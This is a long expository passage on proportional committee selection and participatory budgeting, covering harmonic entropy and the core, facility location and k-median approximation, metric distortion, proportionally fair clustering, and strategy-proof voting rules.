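Becker and colleagues use an election with four voters and eight places to show what can go wrong without the price cap. Ann approves p1, p2 and p3, and Ben approves p1, p2 and p4. Cem and Dee both approve s1 to s6. The quota is half a voter, so each voter's share covers two projects.

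The committee of p1, p2 and all six s-projects ties for the highest PAV score, but Ann and Ben block it. They could use their four places for p1, p2, p3 and p4, which would give them three projects each instead of two.

With even payments, Ann and Ben each pay 1/3 for p1 and 1/3 for p2, so each project receives 2/3 although its price is only 1/2. If they paid no more than the price, they would spend at most 1 unit on both projects and have at least 1 unit left. At least one of them would then have 1/2 or more, which is enough for p3 or p4. PAV does not account for this leftover money because it counts the two as having spent more than their projects cost.

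Peters proved that eight is the largest number of places for which PAV's winners always include a stable committee. With up to eight places, a good tie-break is therefore enough to find one, but with more, it may not be. An example from the paper on voter types has three voters and 18 places. Two voters approve the same ten projects plus a different one each, and the third approves eight others. PAV selects the ten shared projects and all eight of the third voter's. The first two voters' share is 12 places, enough for all their projects, which would give them 11 each instead of 10.

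### Harmonic entropy

Payments sometimes have to be uneven to respect the price cap. Becker and colleagues therefore use a score, which they call harmonic entropy, that works for uneven payments but keeps the link between a voter's reserve and the value of a new project. If a voter with u approved projects divides her money evenly, the score equals her PAV score, 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/u. It decreases as her payments become more uneven.

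The definition of harmonic entropy uses a step called the Robin Hood operator, which adds one more project. It cuts a voter's largest amounts down to a common level, chosen so that the money removed exactly funds the new project at that level. By definition, each step raises the harmonic entropy by the voter's largest amount before the step, which is her reserve. After enough steps all the amounts are equal and the harmonic entropy is known, so one can subtract the increases to find its starting value.

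Suppose a voter keeps 1/2 and pays 1/3 and 1/6 for two projects.

| Projects added | Her amounts | Largest amount |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/2 |
| One | 5/18, 5/18, 5/18, 1/6 | 5/18 |
| Two | 5/24, 5/24, 5/24, 5/24, 1/6 | 5/24 |
| Three | Six amounts of 1/6 | 1/6 |

In the last row, she has five projects and a reserve, all equal, so the harmonic entropy is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 137/60. The three steps added 1/2, 5/18 and 5/24, so the harmonic entropy of the original payments is 467/360, or about 1.30. Equal payments for two projects would give 1.5.

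The harmonic entropy rule scores each committee by the highest total entropy its voters can reach with payments that meet the budget, reserve and price cap conditions, and selects the committee with the highest score. The remaining condition, on rejected projects, follows from a version of the swap argument.

- **Adding a project:** Suppose a rejected project's supporters have at least q in reserve. A Robin Hood step for each of them raises the total by the sum of their reserves. If the new project now receives more than q, one can mix the new payments with the old ones until it receives exactly q. Becker and colleagues prove that the total still rises by at least q.
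- **Removing a project:** Let voters move their reserves to selected projects that they approve and that are below the price cap, for as long as possible. There are now k + 1 projects and at most n units of money, so some project receives at most n/(k + 1). If the committee drops this project, its supporters can keep what they paid for it as their new reserve. The total falls by at most the amount that the project received.

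The swap raises the total because q is more than n/(k + 1). A committee with the highest total therefore meets all four conditions and is in the core.

In the election with four voters, the price cap changes the result. If the committee is p1, p2 and the six s-projects, Ann and Ben can each pay only 1/4 for each of their two projects and must keep 1/2. This gives each of them a harmonic entropy of 4/3 instead of 3/2.

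| Committee | Projects for Ann, Ben, Cem and Dee | PAV score | Harmonic entropy | In the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1, p2 and six s-projects | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 7.90 | 7.57 | No |
| p1, p2, p3 and five s-projects | 3, 2, 5, 5 | 7.90 | 7.79 | Yes |
| p1, p2, p3, p4 and four s-projects | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 7.83 | 7.83 | Yes |

The harmonic entropy rule selects the last committee, which gives each pair the four places its share can buy. When a PAV winner's even payments already respect the price cap, as in the town of 16, the new rule selects that committee too.

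### Finding a stable committee

Finding the committee with the highest harmonic score is NP-hard, but the proof only requires a committee whose score no single swap raises by n/(k(k + 1)) or more. A search can start with any committee and make swaps that raise the score by at least half this amount until none remain. The score can't exceed n × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k), so the search ends after at most 2k(k + 1)(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k) swaps. This limit is 83 for four places and about 3,000 for 20, regardless of the number of voters.

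The search therefore takes polynomial time, but it is far from practical for a city. To choose 20 of Warsaw's 138 projects, it solves up to 2,361 linear programs before each swap. In Becker and colleagues' version, each program has more than 50,000 variables for every voter who approves a selected project. Merging identical ballots would help, and a faster method may well exist, since the proof was not designed for speed.

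The ABCVotingLean project has verified the existence theorem for the Hare quota in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Becker and colleagues also prove the theorem for the smaller Droop quota, under which a group must have more than n/(k + 1) voters for each project. When three projects are selected, a group of 51% of the voters can claim only one under the Hare quota but two under the Droop quota.

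### Unequal costs and numerical values

Skowron's rule that subtracts points for every dollar spent extends this method to projects with different costs and to any additive utilities between 0 and 1. The price cap for a project becomes n × cost/b, the number of voters whose shares would together cover its cost. A voter's reserve is now what she would pay for a project worth 1 to her, and she pays proportionally less for a project worth less.

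As before, one charges each member of a group for the set T that it proposes. If r_i is her reserve, her charges come to at least

1 − r_i + r_i × (u_i(T) − u_i(W)).

This is at least 1 if she gains at least 1 unit of utility, and the group then can't afford T. If she gains less, her charges may be below 1, and the argument fails. This is why the rule's guarantee, the **core up to one**, stops at gains of 1. For every set T that a group's share can buy, at least one member has

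u_i(T) < u_i(W) + 1.

With approval utilities both sides are whole numbers, so u_i(T) < u_i(W) + 1 means u_i(T) ≤ u_i(W), which is the core itself.

With approval utilities, the core is therefore never empty, whatever the projects cost. The three villages had an empty core only because cost utilities gave a road more weight than a small project. If each approved project counts as 1, building all six of the villages' own projects is stable, because no group could give every member more than two projects.

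### How weak "up to one" can be

For other utilities, if the organisers scale each voter's values so that her highest is 1, one unit is the value of her favourite project. In the town with two districts, the values 3, 2 and 1 become 1, 2/3 and 1/3. The core up to one then allows all three places to go to the same district. Two voters in the other district could buy a project, but it would be worth 1 to one of them and only 2/3 to the other, so they wouldn't both gain a full unit.

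The guarantee is weakest when a voter values one project far more than any other. Suppose 100 voters have a budget of $1 million. Thirty of them value a swimming pool at 100, but it costs the whole budget. They also value ten small projects at 9 each, and these cost $30,000 each. Nobody else wants any of these projects. The 30 voters' share is $300,000, which pays for all ten small projects. After scaling, the pool is worth 1 and the small projects 0.09 each, or 0.9 in total. A gain of 0.9 is less than one unit, so the city can give these voters nothing and still meet the guarantee.

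The Method of Equal Shares would fund all ten projects, since each of the 30 voters has $10,000 and pays $1,000 per project. Its guarantee, EJR up to one, is also stronger here. In Skowron's definition, the extra project that may make up a group's shortfall must come from the set the group could have bought, so here it is worth 0.09 rather than 1.

Skowron's rule does better than its guarantee, but it funds only four of the ten projects, because each further one would add less to the total entropy than the rule subtracts for its cost. If nobody had proposed the pool, the small projects would be the voters' favourites and would each be worth 1 after scaling. The rule would then fund all ten, so these voters lose six projects because someone proposed a pool that the city was never going to build.

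## Facility location as the same problem in terms of distance

The rules so far measure what voters gain from the selected projects. If we instead measure how far each voter is from getting what she wants, the problem becomes facility location, the problem of choosing where to open clinics, shops or depots so that customers have short journeys.

### From voters to customers

| Choosing projects | Locating facilities |
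|---|---|
| Project | Possible site |
| Voter | Customer |
| Committee of size k | k open sites |
| Dissatisfaction with a project | Distance to a site |
| Cost of a project | Cost of opening a site |
| Limit on how many people a project serves | Capacity of a site |

The distance need not be physical. *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation* (Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann, 2013) calls it misrepresentation. With rankings, the usual measure is the number of projects a voter ranks above the one she uses, which is 0 for her first choice and m − 1 for her last. With approval ballots, it is 0 for an approved project and 1 for any other.

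Voting models in which each person uses one project correspond to well-known location problems:

- **k-median** opens k sites and minimizes the total distance from customers to their nearest open site. This is the Chamberlin–Courant rule.
- **k-median with capacity limits** adds a maximum number of customers per site. If every site must serve the same number, this is Monroe's rule.
- **k-center** minimizes the greatest distance that any customer has to travel. Betzler and colleagues study the matching versions of both voting rules, which judge a committee by its worst-off voter.
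- **Facility location with opening costs** sets no limit on the number of sites and minimizes total distance plus the cost of opening them. It matches Lu and Boutilier's variant without a budget, which maximizes total score minus total cost.

Suppose 20 households live along a road, 16 of them at kilometre 0, three at kilometre 4 and one at kilometre 10. The council can open two clinics, choosing from sites at kilometres 0, 1, 4 and 10. The table gives distances in kilometres for four of the six pairs of sites, with the lowest figure in each column in bold. The other two pairs are not best in any column.

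| Clinics at | Total to the nearest clinic | Greatest distance | Total if each clinic serves ten households | Total to both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 18 | 9 | **24** | **56** |
| 0 and 4 | **6** | 6 | 30 | 92 |
| 0 and 10 | 12 | 4 | 78 | 200 |
| 1 and 10 | 25 | **3** | 88 | 212 |

The k-median solution puts the clinics at kilometres 0 and 4, so only one household has to travel. The k-center solution puts them at kilometres 1 and 10, so 19 households have to travel but none goes further than 3 km. With equal capacities, the best locations are kilometres 0 and 1, because one clinic can't serve all 16 households at kilometre 0, and the other six would have to travel 4 km if the second clinic were at kilometre 4.

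With opening costs, the council also decides how many clinics to open. The lowest total distance is 22 km with one clinic, 6 km with two and 0 km with three. If opening a clinic counts as much as f km of travel, one clinic is best when f is above 16, two when f is between 6 and 16, and three when f is below 6.

The last column assumes that households visit both clinics equally often, perhaps because each has a different specialist. As with additive utilities, each site then adds a fixed amount to the total distance whatever else is open, so the top-k rule applies with distances instead of scores. The four sites have totals of 22, 34, 70 and 178 km, and the council opens the two with the lowest totals, at 0 and 1. Munagala and colleagues study the cases in between, in which a voter counts her best s members of the committee. They note that the version with distances is fault-tolerant k-median,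 in which customers need backup sites.

Minimizing the total distance can make the greatest distance much larger, and vice versa. Suppose two towns a kilometre apart have 10,000 households each, and one more household lives 100 km from both. A clinic in each town gives a total of 100 km and a greatest distance of 100 km. Moving one clinic to the remote household gives a total of 10,000 km and a greatest distance of 1 km. Each choice is 100 times worse than the other by one of the two measures, and larger towns and a more remote household would make this factor arbitrarily large.

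In *Optimizing Multiple Simultaneous Objectives for Voting and Facility Location*, Han, Jerrett and Anshelevich (2022) prove that, when choosing a single site, some site is always within a factor of 1 + √2, about 2.41, of the best for both total distance and greatest distance. If the site with the lowest greatest distance has a total R times the minimum, then the site with the lowest total has a greatest distance at most 2 + 1/R times the minimum. When R is at most 1 + √2, the council can open the first site. Otherwise 2 + 1/R is below 1 + √2, and it can open the second.

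### Easy as satisfaction, hard as dissatisfaction

A voter whose best selected project is in position r has m − r points of Borda satisfaction and r − 1 points of dissatisfaction. These add up to m − 1, so maximizing total satisfaction and minimizing total dissatisfaction select the same committees, as *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) notes.

Maximizing satisfaction and minimizing dissatisfaction differ greatly when the answer is only approximate. Suppose there are 101 projects, the best committee gives the average voter her second choice, and an algorithm's committee gives her only her eleventh. The algorithm's committee achieves 91% of the maximum satisfaction (90 points out of a possible 99) but has ten times the minimum dissatisfaction.

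The difference is sharpest when the minimum dissatisfaction is zero. With approval ballots, total dissatisfaction is the number of voters who approve no selected project, so the minimum is zero when some committee gives every voter an approved project. Any multiple of zero is still zero, so an algorithm with any approximation ratio would have to find such a committee, which means solving the hitting set problem. An approximation algorithm for maximizing satisfaction can leave some voters without an approved project and still meet its guarantee.

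With rankings, a zero total is easy to recognise, because it requires all the first choices to fit into the committee. Skowron and colleagues therefore use a different argument to show that no quick algorithm has a constant ratio r for dissatisfaction unless P = NP. They again use the problem of lighting n streets with lamps on k street corners. Each street becomes a voter, and each corner becomes a lamp project with rn − 1 dummy projects attached. A voter ranks the lamp at one end of her street first, the lamp at the other end second, the dummies attached to that second lamp next, and everything else last.

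- If k lamps can light every street, choosing them gives each voter her first or second choice. Total Borda dissatisfaction is then at most n, so the algorithm must return a committee with at most rn.
- A voter who gets neither lamp nor any of those dummies has a dissatisfaction of at least rn + 1 by herself. A committee with a total of at most rn therefore has a lamp or a dummy for one end of every street. Replacing each dummy with the lamp at its corner lights every street.

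The algorithm would thus solve the lamp problem. Skowron and colleagues prove the same result for Monroe's rule, and for the worst-off voter under both rules. For Monroe's rule, the result holds even if the algorithm may choose several times as many projects and assign several times as many voters to each.

Their results for total satisfaction are much better. With Borda scores, a fast algorithm achieves about 71.5% of the maximum for Monroe's rule, and for Chamberlin–Courant one can get arbitrarily close to the maximum. But there is again no constant approximation ratio for the satisfaction of the worst-off voter.

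### What choosing by lot achieves

Munagala and colleagues compare algorithms with a committee chosen at random. The k selected projects divide a voter's ranking of m projects into k + 1 stretches of rejected ones, which have the same average length, (m − k)/(k + 1). Her best selected project comes just after the first stretch, so its average position is

(m − k)/(k + 1) + 1 = (m + 1)/(k + 1).

If 20 of Warsaw's 138 projects are drawn at random, a voter's favourite among them has an expected rank of 139/21, or about 6.6. A random draw would therefore give the average voter about 96% of the maximum Borda satisfaction without using the ballots. When the committee is large, a satisfaction ratio of 90% or 95% is thus weak evidence that an algorithm takes voters' preferences into account.

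The greedy algorithm's average position is at most twice the random average, so at most 13.2 in this example, and Munagala and colleagues show that in some elections it comes close to this limit. The Banzhaf rule, which also adds one project at a time, never does worse than the random average. At each step, it adds the project that would give the best average position if a random draw then filled the remaining places. At least one project always does as well as the average over all of them, so the expected result never gets worse.

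In the worst case, no quick algorithm can do much better. Munagala and colleagues prove that none can reliably distinguish elections in which hardly any committee beats the random average from elections in which the best committee is many times better than that average. The proof assumes that randomized algorithms can't quickly solve every problem in NP without error, a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

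The Banzhaf rule needs k in advance, so a larger budget may change the projects it picks first. The greedy algorithm only adds to its list, but in some elections every method that never drops a project as k grows gives an average position at least 1.5% worse than a random committee's.

Real voters often agree enough to make the problem easier. *Map of Elections* (2024) reports experiments in which four approximation algorithms, including the greedy algorithm and the Banzhaf rule, had average satisfaction ratios close to 1. The algorithms did worst when the rankings were closest to uniformly random.

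### Projects along a line

In the easy case mentioned earlier, preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the projects lie along a line and each voter likes projects less the farther they are from her favourite in either direction. Households on a road that care only about distance have such preferences. For this case, Betzler and colleagues give fast algorithms for the Chamberlin–Courant rule and for the versions of that rule and Monroe's that judge a selection by its worst-off voter. Monroe's rule in its usual form remains NP-hard.

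For Chamberlin–Courant, one can build the committee from left to right. Suppose that p is the rightmost project selected so far and the group adds q, which lies further to the right. A voter who prefers q to p has her favourite somewhere to the right of p, so p was the best project she had. A voter who prefers p to q gains nothing. If s_i(p) is voter i's satisfaction with p, the total gain from adding q is therefore

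g(p, q) = Σ_i max(s_i(q) − s_i(p), 0),

which doesn't depend on the projects to the left of p. Let T(j, q) be the highest total satisfaction from j projects of which q is the rightmost. Then T(j, q) is the largest value of T(j − 1, p) + g(p, q) over all projects p to the left of q. With 138 projects there are 9,453 pairs, so finding the best 20 takes fewer than 200,000 additions once one has the gains.

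This method fails for Monroe's rule because a voter's best selected project may be full. It also depends on the line. *Computing Thiele Rules on Interval Elections and their Generalizations* (2026) shows that the Chamberlin–Courant rule is NP-hard again for approval ballots that can be drawn on a tree, with each voter and each project occupying a connected part of it. This is because the tree can be a star with each project at the end of its own branch. Any group of projects then becomes connected once the centre is added, so the tree does not restrict the ballots.

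The general problem is easy when the number of projects, m, is small, because one can try every subset. A small number of places, k, helps less. Trying every set of k projects takes about m^k steps, and Betzler and colleagues show that the problem is W[2]-hard with respect to k. Researchers therefore doubt that any algorithm can solve it in time bounded by some function of k multiplied by a fixed power of the input size.

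This doubt followed from the exponential time hypothesis until the hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. The refutation does not supply a faster algorithm for small committees, and none may exist. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider points out that every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis now has a false premise. He also calculates that OpenAI's new algorithm is still an exhaustive search for any input that fits in a computer's memory.

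### What the triangle inequality adds

Physical distances satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Approval ballots can violate it if a voter's distance is 0 to projects they approve and 1 to the others. Suppose Ann approves only p, and Ben approves p and q. Ann could go to p, then to Ben, then to q at a total distance of 0, but her direct distance to q is 1.

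Without the triangle inequality, k-median has no finite approximation ratio unless P = NP. *An improved approximation algorithm for k-Median* (2025) explains that this holds even if the algorithm may open nearly ln n times as many sites as the solution it is compared with, where n is the number of customers. Opening fewer than 1 + 2 ln(n/k) times as many sites is enough to match the best cost with k sites.

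When distances satisfy the triangle inequality, constant ratios are possible. For k-center, *The price of incrementality in k-center clustering* (Kozma, 2026) describes a greedy method that Gonzalez published in 1985. It opens the first site at any customer's location, then repeatedly opens one at the customer furthest from their nearest open site, until k are open. The greatest distance from any customer to the nearest site is then at most twice the minimum possible, R. If some customer were more than 2R from every site, that customer and the k customers at the sites would all be more than 2R from each other. But in the best solution, two of these k + 1 customers must share a site, and each is within R of it, so they are at most 2R apart.

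For k-median, the limit is 1 + 2/e, or about 1.74. This number comes from instances in which each voter is at distance 1 from the projects she approves and 3 from the others. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality because any indirect route from a voter to a project has at least three steps. Even if some k projects reach every voter, it is NP-hard to find k that reach more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of them, about 63%. The average distance is then (1 − 1/e) × 1 + (1/e) × 3 = 1 + 2/e, while the best possible is 1. Anand and Lee (2024), in *Separating k-Median from the Supplier Version*, note that the known limit is lower, 1 + 1/e or about 1.37, if every customer's location is also a possible site.

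Buhai, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Better-than-2 Approximation for k-Median Part I* that algorithms took more than 20 years to reach the limit. For a long time, the best ratio was just above 3, achieved by starting with any k sites and swapping a few at a time as long as the total distance falls. Other methods lowered it to 2.613 and, in 2025, to just above 2. Buhai and colleagues reached 1.95 in October 2026. That month, OpenAI announced an algorithm whose ratio can be made as close to 1 + 2/e as one likes, so only the running time is left to improve.

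Many of these methods treat k-median as facility location with opening costs, and raise the cost of opening a site until only k sites are worth opening. Sometimes no opening cost gives exactly k sites. Suppose three villages of ten households each lie 1 km from a crossroads, in different directions, and clinics can open at the crossroads or in any village. The lowest total distance is 30 km with one clinic, 20 km with two and 0 with three. Two clinics are better than one only if the opening cost is below 10 km, and better than three only if it is above 20 km, so no opening cost leads to exactly two. The algorithm must then combine a solution with too few sites and one with too many, and this step used to double the approximation ratio.

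For facility location with opening costs, the limit is about 1.463, the solution of α = 1 + 2e^(−α). Hajiaghayi, Mahdian and Mirrokni (2026), in *Metric Facility Location at the Approximation Threshold*, reach it by building on OpenAI's method:

1. They allow sites to be partly open, which makes the best plan easy to compute.
2. They round this plan to whole sites. Rounding does not raise the opening costs and multiplies travel by at most about 1 + 2/e.
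3. They open further sites that save more travel than they cost.

A parameter s controls the balance between the two kinds of cost. Opening costs are at most 1 + ln s times those of the plan, and travel costs are at most 1 + 2/(es) times. At s ≈ 1.59, both factors are about 1.463. Hajiaghayi and colleagues note that the lower bound needs only P ≠ NP, so the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis does not affect it.

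The refutation does affect some results for customers in a plane or another space with few dimensions. Algorithms there can come within any chosen percentage of the best solution, but they take longer as the percentage shrinks. A 2026 proof that this slowdown is nearly unavoidable for k-means, which minimizes squared distances, assumed a stronger form of the hypothesis, so it no longer establishes that conclusion.

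Good approximation ratios are harder to obtain when facilities have capacity limits. *A Constant-Factor Approximation for Capacitated Facility Location with Outliers* (2026) gives a ratio of about 5.45 for a version with opening costs in which the planner may leave some customers unserved. Its author had reached 6.67 before using the AI model GPT-6.1 Sol to improve the ratio.

These algorithms can be applied to voters' rankings, since Munagala and colleagues point out that any set of rankings fits some distances that satisfy the triangle inequality, but a ratio of 1.74 then guarantees very little about the original rankings. For example, let a voter's distance to her r-th choice be m + r. Every distance then lies between m + 1 and 2m, so a three-step detour is never shorter than the direct route. Adding m to each voter's distance doesn't change which committee is best, but it makes every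 committee's total less than twice the minimum.

### Choosing sites from rankings alone

A council may know how residents rank the sites but not how far they live from each one. A rule's metric distortion measures how much worse its choice can be because the distances are unknown. It is the largest possible ratio of the total distance for the sites the rule chooses to the lowest possible total, over all distances that fit the rankings.

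When one site is chosen from two options, a majority vote has a distortion of at most 3. Suppose at least half of the n voters rank a above b, and the two sites are a distance D apart. Each of these voters is at least D/2 from b, so the total distance to b is at least nD/4. If the council opens a, none of these voters travels further than they would to b, and each of the others travels at most D further. The total therefore rises by at most nD/2, which is at most twice the total distance to b. The ratio is exactly 3 if half the voters live at b and the other half live midway between the sites and vote for a. Anshelevich and colleagues report that a more complicated rule guarantees 3 for any number of options, and that no deterministic rule can do better.

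With two sites to open, the guarantee is already much worse. Suppose 50 voters rank the sites a, b, c, another 50 rank them b, a, c, and one ranks them c, b, a.

- If the council rejects c, then a and b might be almost next to each other and c far away. The ratio has no limit.
- If it rejects a or b, the sites might be at kilometres 0, 1 and 2, with each voter living at her favourite. Fifty people would then travel 1 km each, although rejecting c would have made only one person do so. The ratio is 50.

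With n voters, the ratio is thus about n/2 at best. With three sites to open, *Constant-Factor Distortion Mechanisms for k-Committee Election* (2025) proves that the ratio has no upper limit. Suppose four voters each live at a different site, and the sites form two pairs far from each other. The rankings show which sites form a pair but not how far apart they are. Whichever site the council rejects, the sites in the other pair may be almost in the same place, so rejecting one of those would have added almost no distance.

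*Fair Committee Selection under Ordinal Preferences and Limited Cardinal Information* (2025) describes methods that keep the ratio constant by asking for a small number of actual distances. Another option is to lower the standard and compare the committee with the best single candidate. *Two Observations on Metric Distortion and Condorcet Winning Sets* (2026) shows that some committee of five always has a total at most 2.74 times that candidate's total. This is only slightly better than 3, even though it takes five places.

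### Proportionally fair clustering

Minimizing total distance can give most of the sites to very few people. Suppose 100 people need three clinics. Two neighbourhoods, 1 km apart, have 45 people each, and two hamlets have five people each and are 100 km from everyone else. The k-median solution puts a clinic in each hamlet and one in a neighbourhood, for a total of 45 km. Leaving out a hamlet would raise the total to 500 km. The 45 people in the other neighbourhood, more than a third of the population, have no clinic of their own, while the ten people in the hamlets have two.

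Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019, known as proportionally fair clustering. It applies the core to people who use only their nearest site. A set of sites X is in the α-core if no group of at least n/k people could open a site y that is more than α times closer for every member, meaning that

α × d(i, y) < d(i, X) for every i in the group,

where d(i, y) is person i's distance to y and d(i, X) is her distance to the nearest site in X. With α = 1, this is the core. It is enough to consider objections that propose one site, because a group that can claim several sites would use them separately, and at least one site would attract n/k people by itself. In the example, the k-median solution is not in the α-core for any α, but a clinic in each neighbourhood and one in a hamlet is in the core.

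The core can be empty, as the earlier example with two districts shows. Each district has three voters and three sites of its own, and the council can open three sites in total. Suppose each voter is 1 km from her first choice, 2 km from her second and 4 km from her third, with preferences rotating as before. One district gets at most one site. Whichever site it is, two of its voters could halve their distances by opening another, and two of six voters are enough to claim one of three sites. The α-core is therefore empty for every α below 2.

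The triangle inequality prevents this cycle from being any worse. If the distances were 1, t and t², a voter could reach her last choice by going to her favourite site, then to the voter who ranks that site second, and then to that voter's favourite, travelling 1 + t + 1 in total. So t² is at most t + 2, which means t is at most 2.

Chen and colleagues also proved that the (1 + √2)-core always contains some set of sites. Their algorithm, Greedy Capture, draws a circle around every possible site and expands all the circles at the same speed. When a circle contains n/k people who don't yet have a site, the algorithm opens its site and assigns them to it. Circles around open sites keep growing, and the algorithm assigns anyone else they reach to those sites. Each site needs n/k new people to open, so at most k sites open.

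Suppose a group of n/k people prefers a site y, and let r be the distance from y to the member who lives furthest away. By the time the circles have radius r, some member must already have a site x within r of her, since otherwise y would have opened. Let zr be this member's distance from y. Moving from x to y would reduce her distance by a factor of at most 1/z. The member who lives furthest from y can reach x by going through y and then the first member's location, a distance of at most r + zr + r, so the move would reduce her distance by a factor of at most 2 + z. Both bounds equal 1 + √2 when z = √2 − 1. For any other z, one of them is smaller, so the members cannot all reduce their distances by a factor greater than 1 + √2.

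For distances in general, the best possible factor lies between the two bounds. Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering*, raised the lower bound from 2 to 2.1508, the first progress in seven years, by a computer search for longer cycles. They first proved that it is enough to search for examples with a single site in which a strict majority can object, because copies of such an example can be placed far apart so that at least one copy gets too few sites. The two districts above are such copies. They also report that Greedy Capture guarantees a factor of 2 for ordinary straight-line distances, and that the core itself is never empty if all travel follows a network without loops.

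In August 2026, the same researchers settled the case in which every person's location is a possible site, as when a panel of citizens must represent a population. *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026) proves that the 2-core is then never empty and that no factor below 2 guarantees this. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol produced the proof after the researchers suggested that it solve the case of one site first and then extend the idea.

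The proof begins by allowing sites to be partly open. A 1967 theorem by Herbert Scarf about cooperative games implies that some plan of this kind exists to which no large enough group objects. For each person i, the radius R_i is the distance within which the plan opens slightly more than 1/(k + 1) of its total site capacity. For any site that a large enough group might propose, at least one member i lives at least R_i away from it.

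The next step turns this plan into whole sites by going through the people in order of increasing radius and opening a site at a person's location if her circle doesn't overlap any circle already chosen. Each chosen circle contains more than 1/(k + 1) of the capacity, so there are at most k of them. Anyone passed over has a circle that overlaps a chosen one of the same size or smaller, so she lives within 2R_i of an open site. The member whose distance to the proposed site is at least R_i would therefore at most halve her distance by switching to it.

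When the possible sites come from a separate list, as with clinics that need a suitable building, this rounding doesn't work because nobody can open a site at a resident's home. The best possible factor in this case is unknown, but it lies between 2.1508 and 2.4142.

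## Truthful and strategic voting on a limited set of projects

Every voting rule relies on ballots that voters could fill in falsely, just as a council can place clinics well only if residents truthfully report where they live. Many rules are strategy-proof, meaning they never reward a voter for misreporting, when a group can afford every project, but a limit on the selection rules out almost all of them.

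### Separate votes without a limit

*Voting by Committees* (Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou, 1991) shows that when voters have separable preferences and may select any set of projects, a rule is strategy-proof and can produce every set exactly when it takes the following form. Each project has its own winning coalitions, which are groups of voters with the power to pass it (the "committees" of the title), and any larger group that contains a winning coalition can also pass the project. Each voter names her favourite set, and the rule selects a project if the voters whose sets include it form one of its winning coalitions. A park might need a simple majority, while a road needs the mayor and any ten residents.

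Under such a rule, a voter's choice on the park affects only the park, and her support can never make it fail. With separable preferences, she can judge each project without considering the others, so she has no reason to misreport.

The harder part of the theorem is that no other rule works. Suppose three voters decide on a park and a pond by majority, except that the pond needs all three votes if the park passes. Two voters want both projects, and the third wants neither. If everyone votes truthfully, the park passes by two votes to one and the pond fails. If one of the two supporters cares more about the pond, she can vote against the park, which then fails, and the pond passes with two votes. She has a reason to lie about the park because the rule links the two decisions.

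Hatsumi, Berga and Serizawa (2014) prove in *A maximal domain for strategy-proof and no-vetoer rules* that separable preferences are a maximal domain for strategy-proof rules under which nobody has a veto. This means that no such rule exists if voters may also have even one other kind of preference.

### Two projects and room for one

In the 2005 paper on constraints, Barberà and colleagues give an example with three voters and two projects, x and y, of which the group can afford at most one. Each voter names her favourite affordable set. If one vote is enough to pass a project, x and y may both pass, and the group can't afford both.

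If a project needs all three votes, the result is always affordable, but voters can gain by lying. Suppose the first voter would like both projects, prefers x to y, and prefers y to nothing, while the other two want only y. If the first voter honestly names x, y has two votes and x has one, so neither passes. If she names y instead, y passes, which she prefers.

A quota of two also always keeps the selection within budget, because three voters can't give two votes to each project. But it has the same flaw. Suppose the first voter names x, the second names y and the third names neither. Nothing passes, and the first voter could again do better by naming y.

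### What a limit leaves

Barberà and colleagues prove that strategy-proof rules under constraints must still work through winning coalitions, but that the coalitions for different projects now depend on one another. They divide the projects into the smallest possible blocks such that any permitted choice within one block is compatible with any permitted choice in the others. For additive preferences, the possible rules depend on how many options each block has:

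- If a block has one option, there is nothing to decide.
- If it has two, the voters can choose between them by any vote in which winning coalitions for the two options can't occur together, such as a majority vote with an odd number of voters.
- If it has three or more, one voter must decide the whole block. Different voters can decide different blocks.

The restriction on blocks with three or more options comes from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, if voters may rank the outcomes in any order and a rule can produce at least three of them, the rule is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship. The theorem applies here because additive values allow voters to put some three options of such a block at the top of their rankings in any order.

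If the group may select at most k of m projects, where k is less than m, selecting one project uses up a place that another could have had. No project can therefore form a block of its own, and the whole list is one block. This block has at least three options, namely no project and each project alone, so any strategy-proof rule that can produce every set of at most k projects is a dictatorship. The same is true if the group must select exactly k projects, except when it chooses one of two, where a majority vote is strategy-proof.

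The city with $7 million is in the same position. It can afford A and B, or either of them with C and D, but not A, B and C, so no project is independent of the rest. The city could avoid a dictatorship by putting only two packages to the vote, such as {A, B} and {A, C, D}. A majority vote between them is strategy-proof, but whoever chooses the packages has much of the power.

### Why separable preferences allow less

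Without constraints on which projects can be selected together, the same rules are strategy-proof for separable preferences as for additive ones. With constraints and more than two possible outcomes, a strategy-proof rule for separable preferences must either be a dictatorship or decide each project by a separate vote, apart from projects that are always or never selected. Under separable preferences, even a majority choice between two projects can therefore be manipulated if the group also has anything else to decide.

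Suppose a resident values a bus line at 6 and a cycle path along the same road at 4. She values the bus line together with a bike-hire station at 8, and the path together with the station at 10. The road has room for either the bus line or the path, and the town decides between them by majority vote. It holds a separate majority vote on the station.

Her favourite affordable set is the path and the station. If the other two voters oppose the station and disagree about the road, an honest ballot gets her the path alone, worth 4. If she votes for the bus line instead, she gets 6. Her preferred use of the road depends on whether the station passes, but she must vote before she knows. A voter with additive preferences would rank the bus line and the path the same way in both cases, so she would have no reason to lie.

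When the limit is "at most k" or "exactly k" projects, additive preferences already lead to a dictatorship, so separable preferences give the same result. The results differ when constraints divide the list into several blocks, as when a town has several sites and two possible uses for each.

### Counting approved projects

These results allow voters to have any additive preference. The top-k rule is strategy-proof for a voter who cares only about how many of her approved projects win, provided that all projects cost the same and the organisers fix the tie-breaking order in advance. Peters (2021) notes in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* that a voter can't gain by voting for a project she doesn't approve or withholding a vote from one she does.

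A voter can turn her honest ballot into any false one by changing one mark at a time. If she withdraws her vote from a project she approves, either the result stays the same or another project replaces it, so she loses one approved project and gains at most one. If she adds a vote for a project she doesn't approve, either the result stays the same or that project replaces another, which can't help her. No step increases her number of approved winners, so the false ballot can't either.

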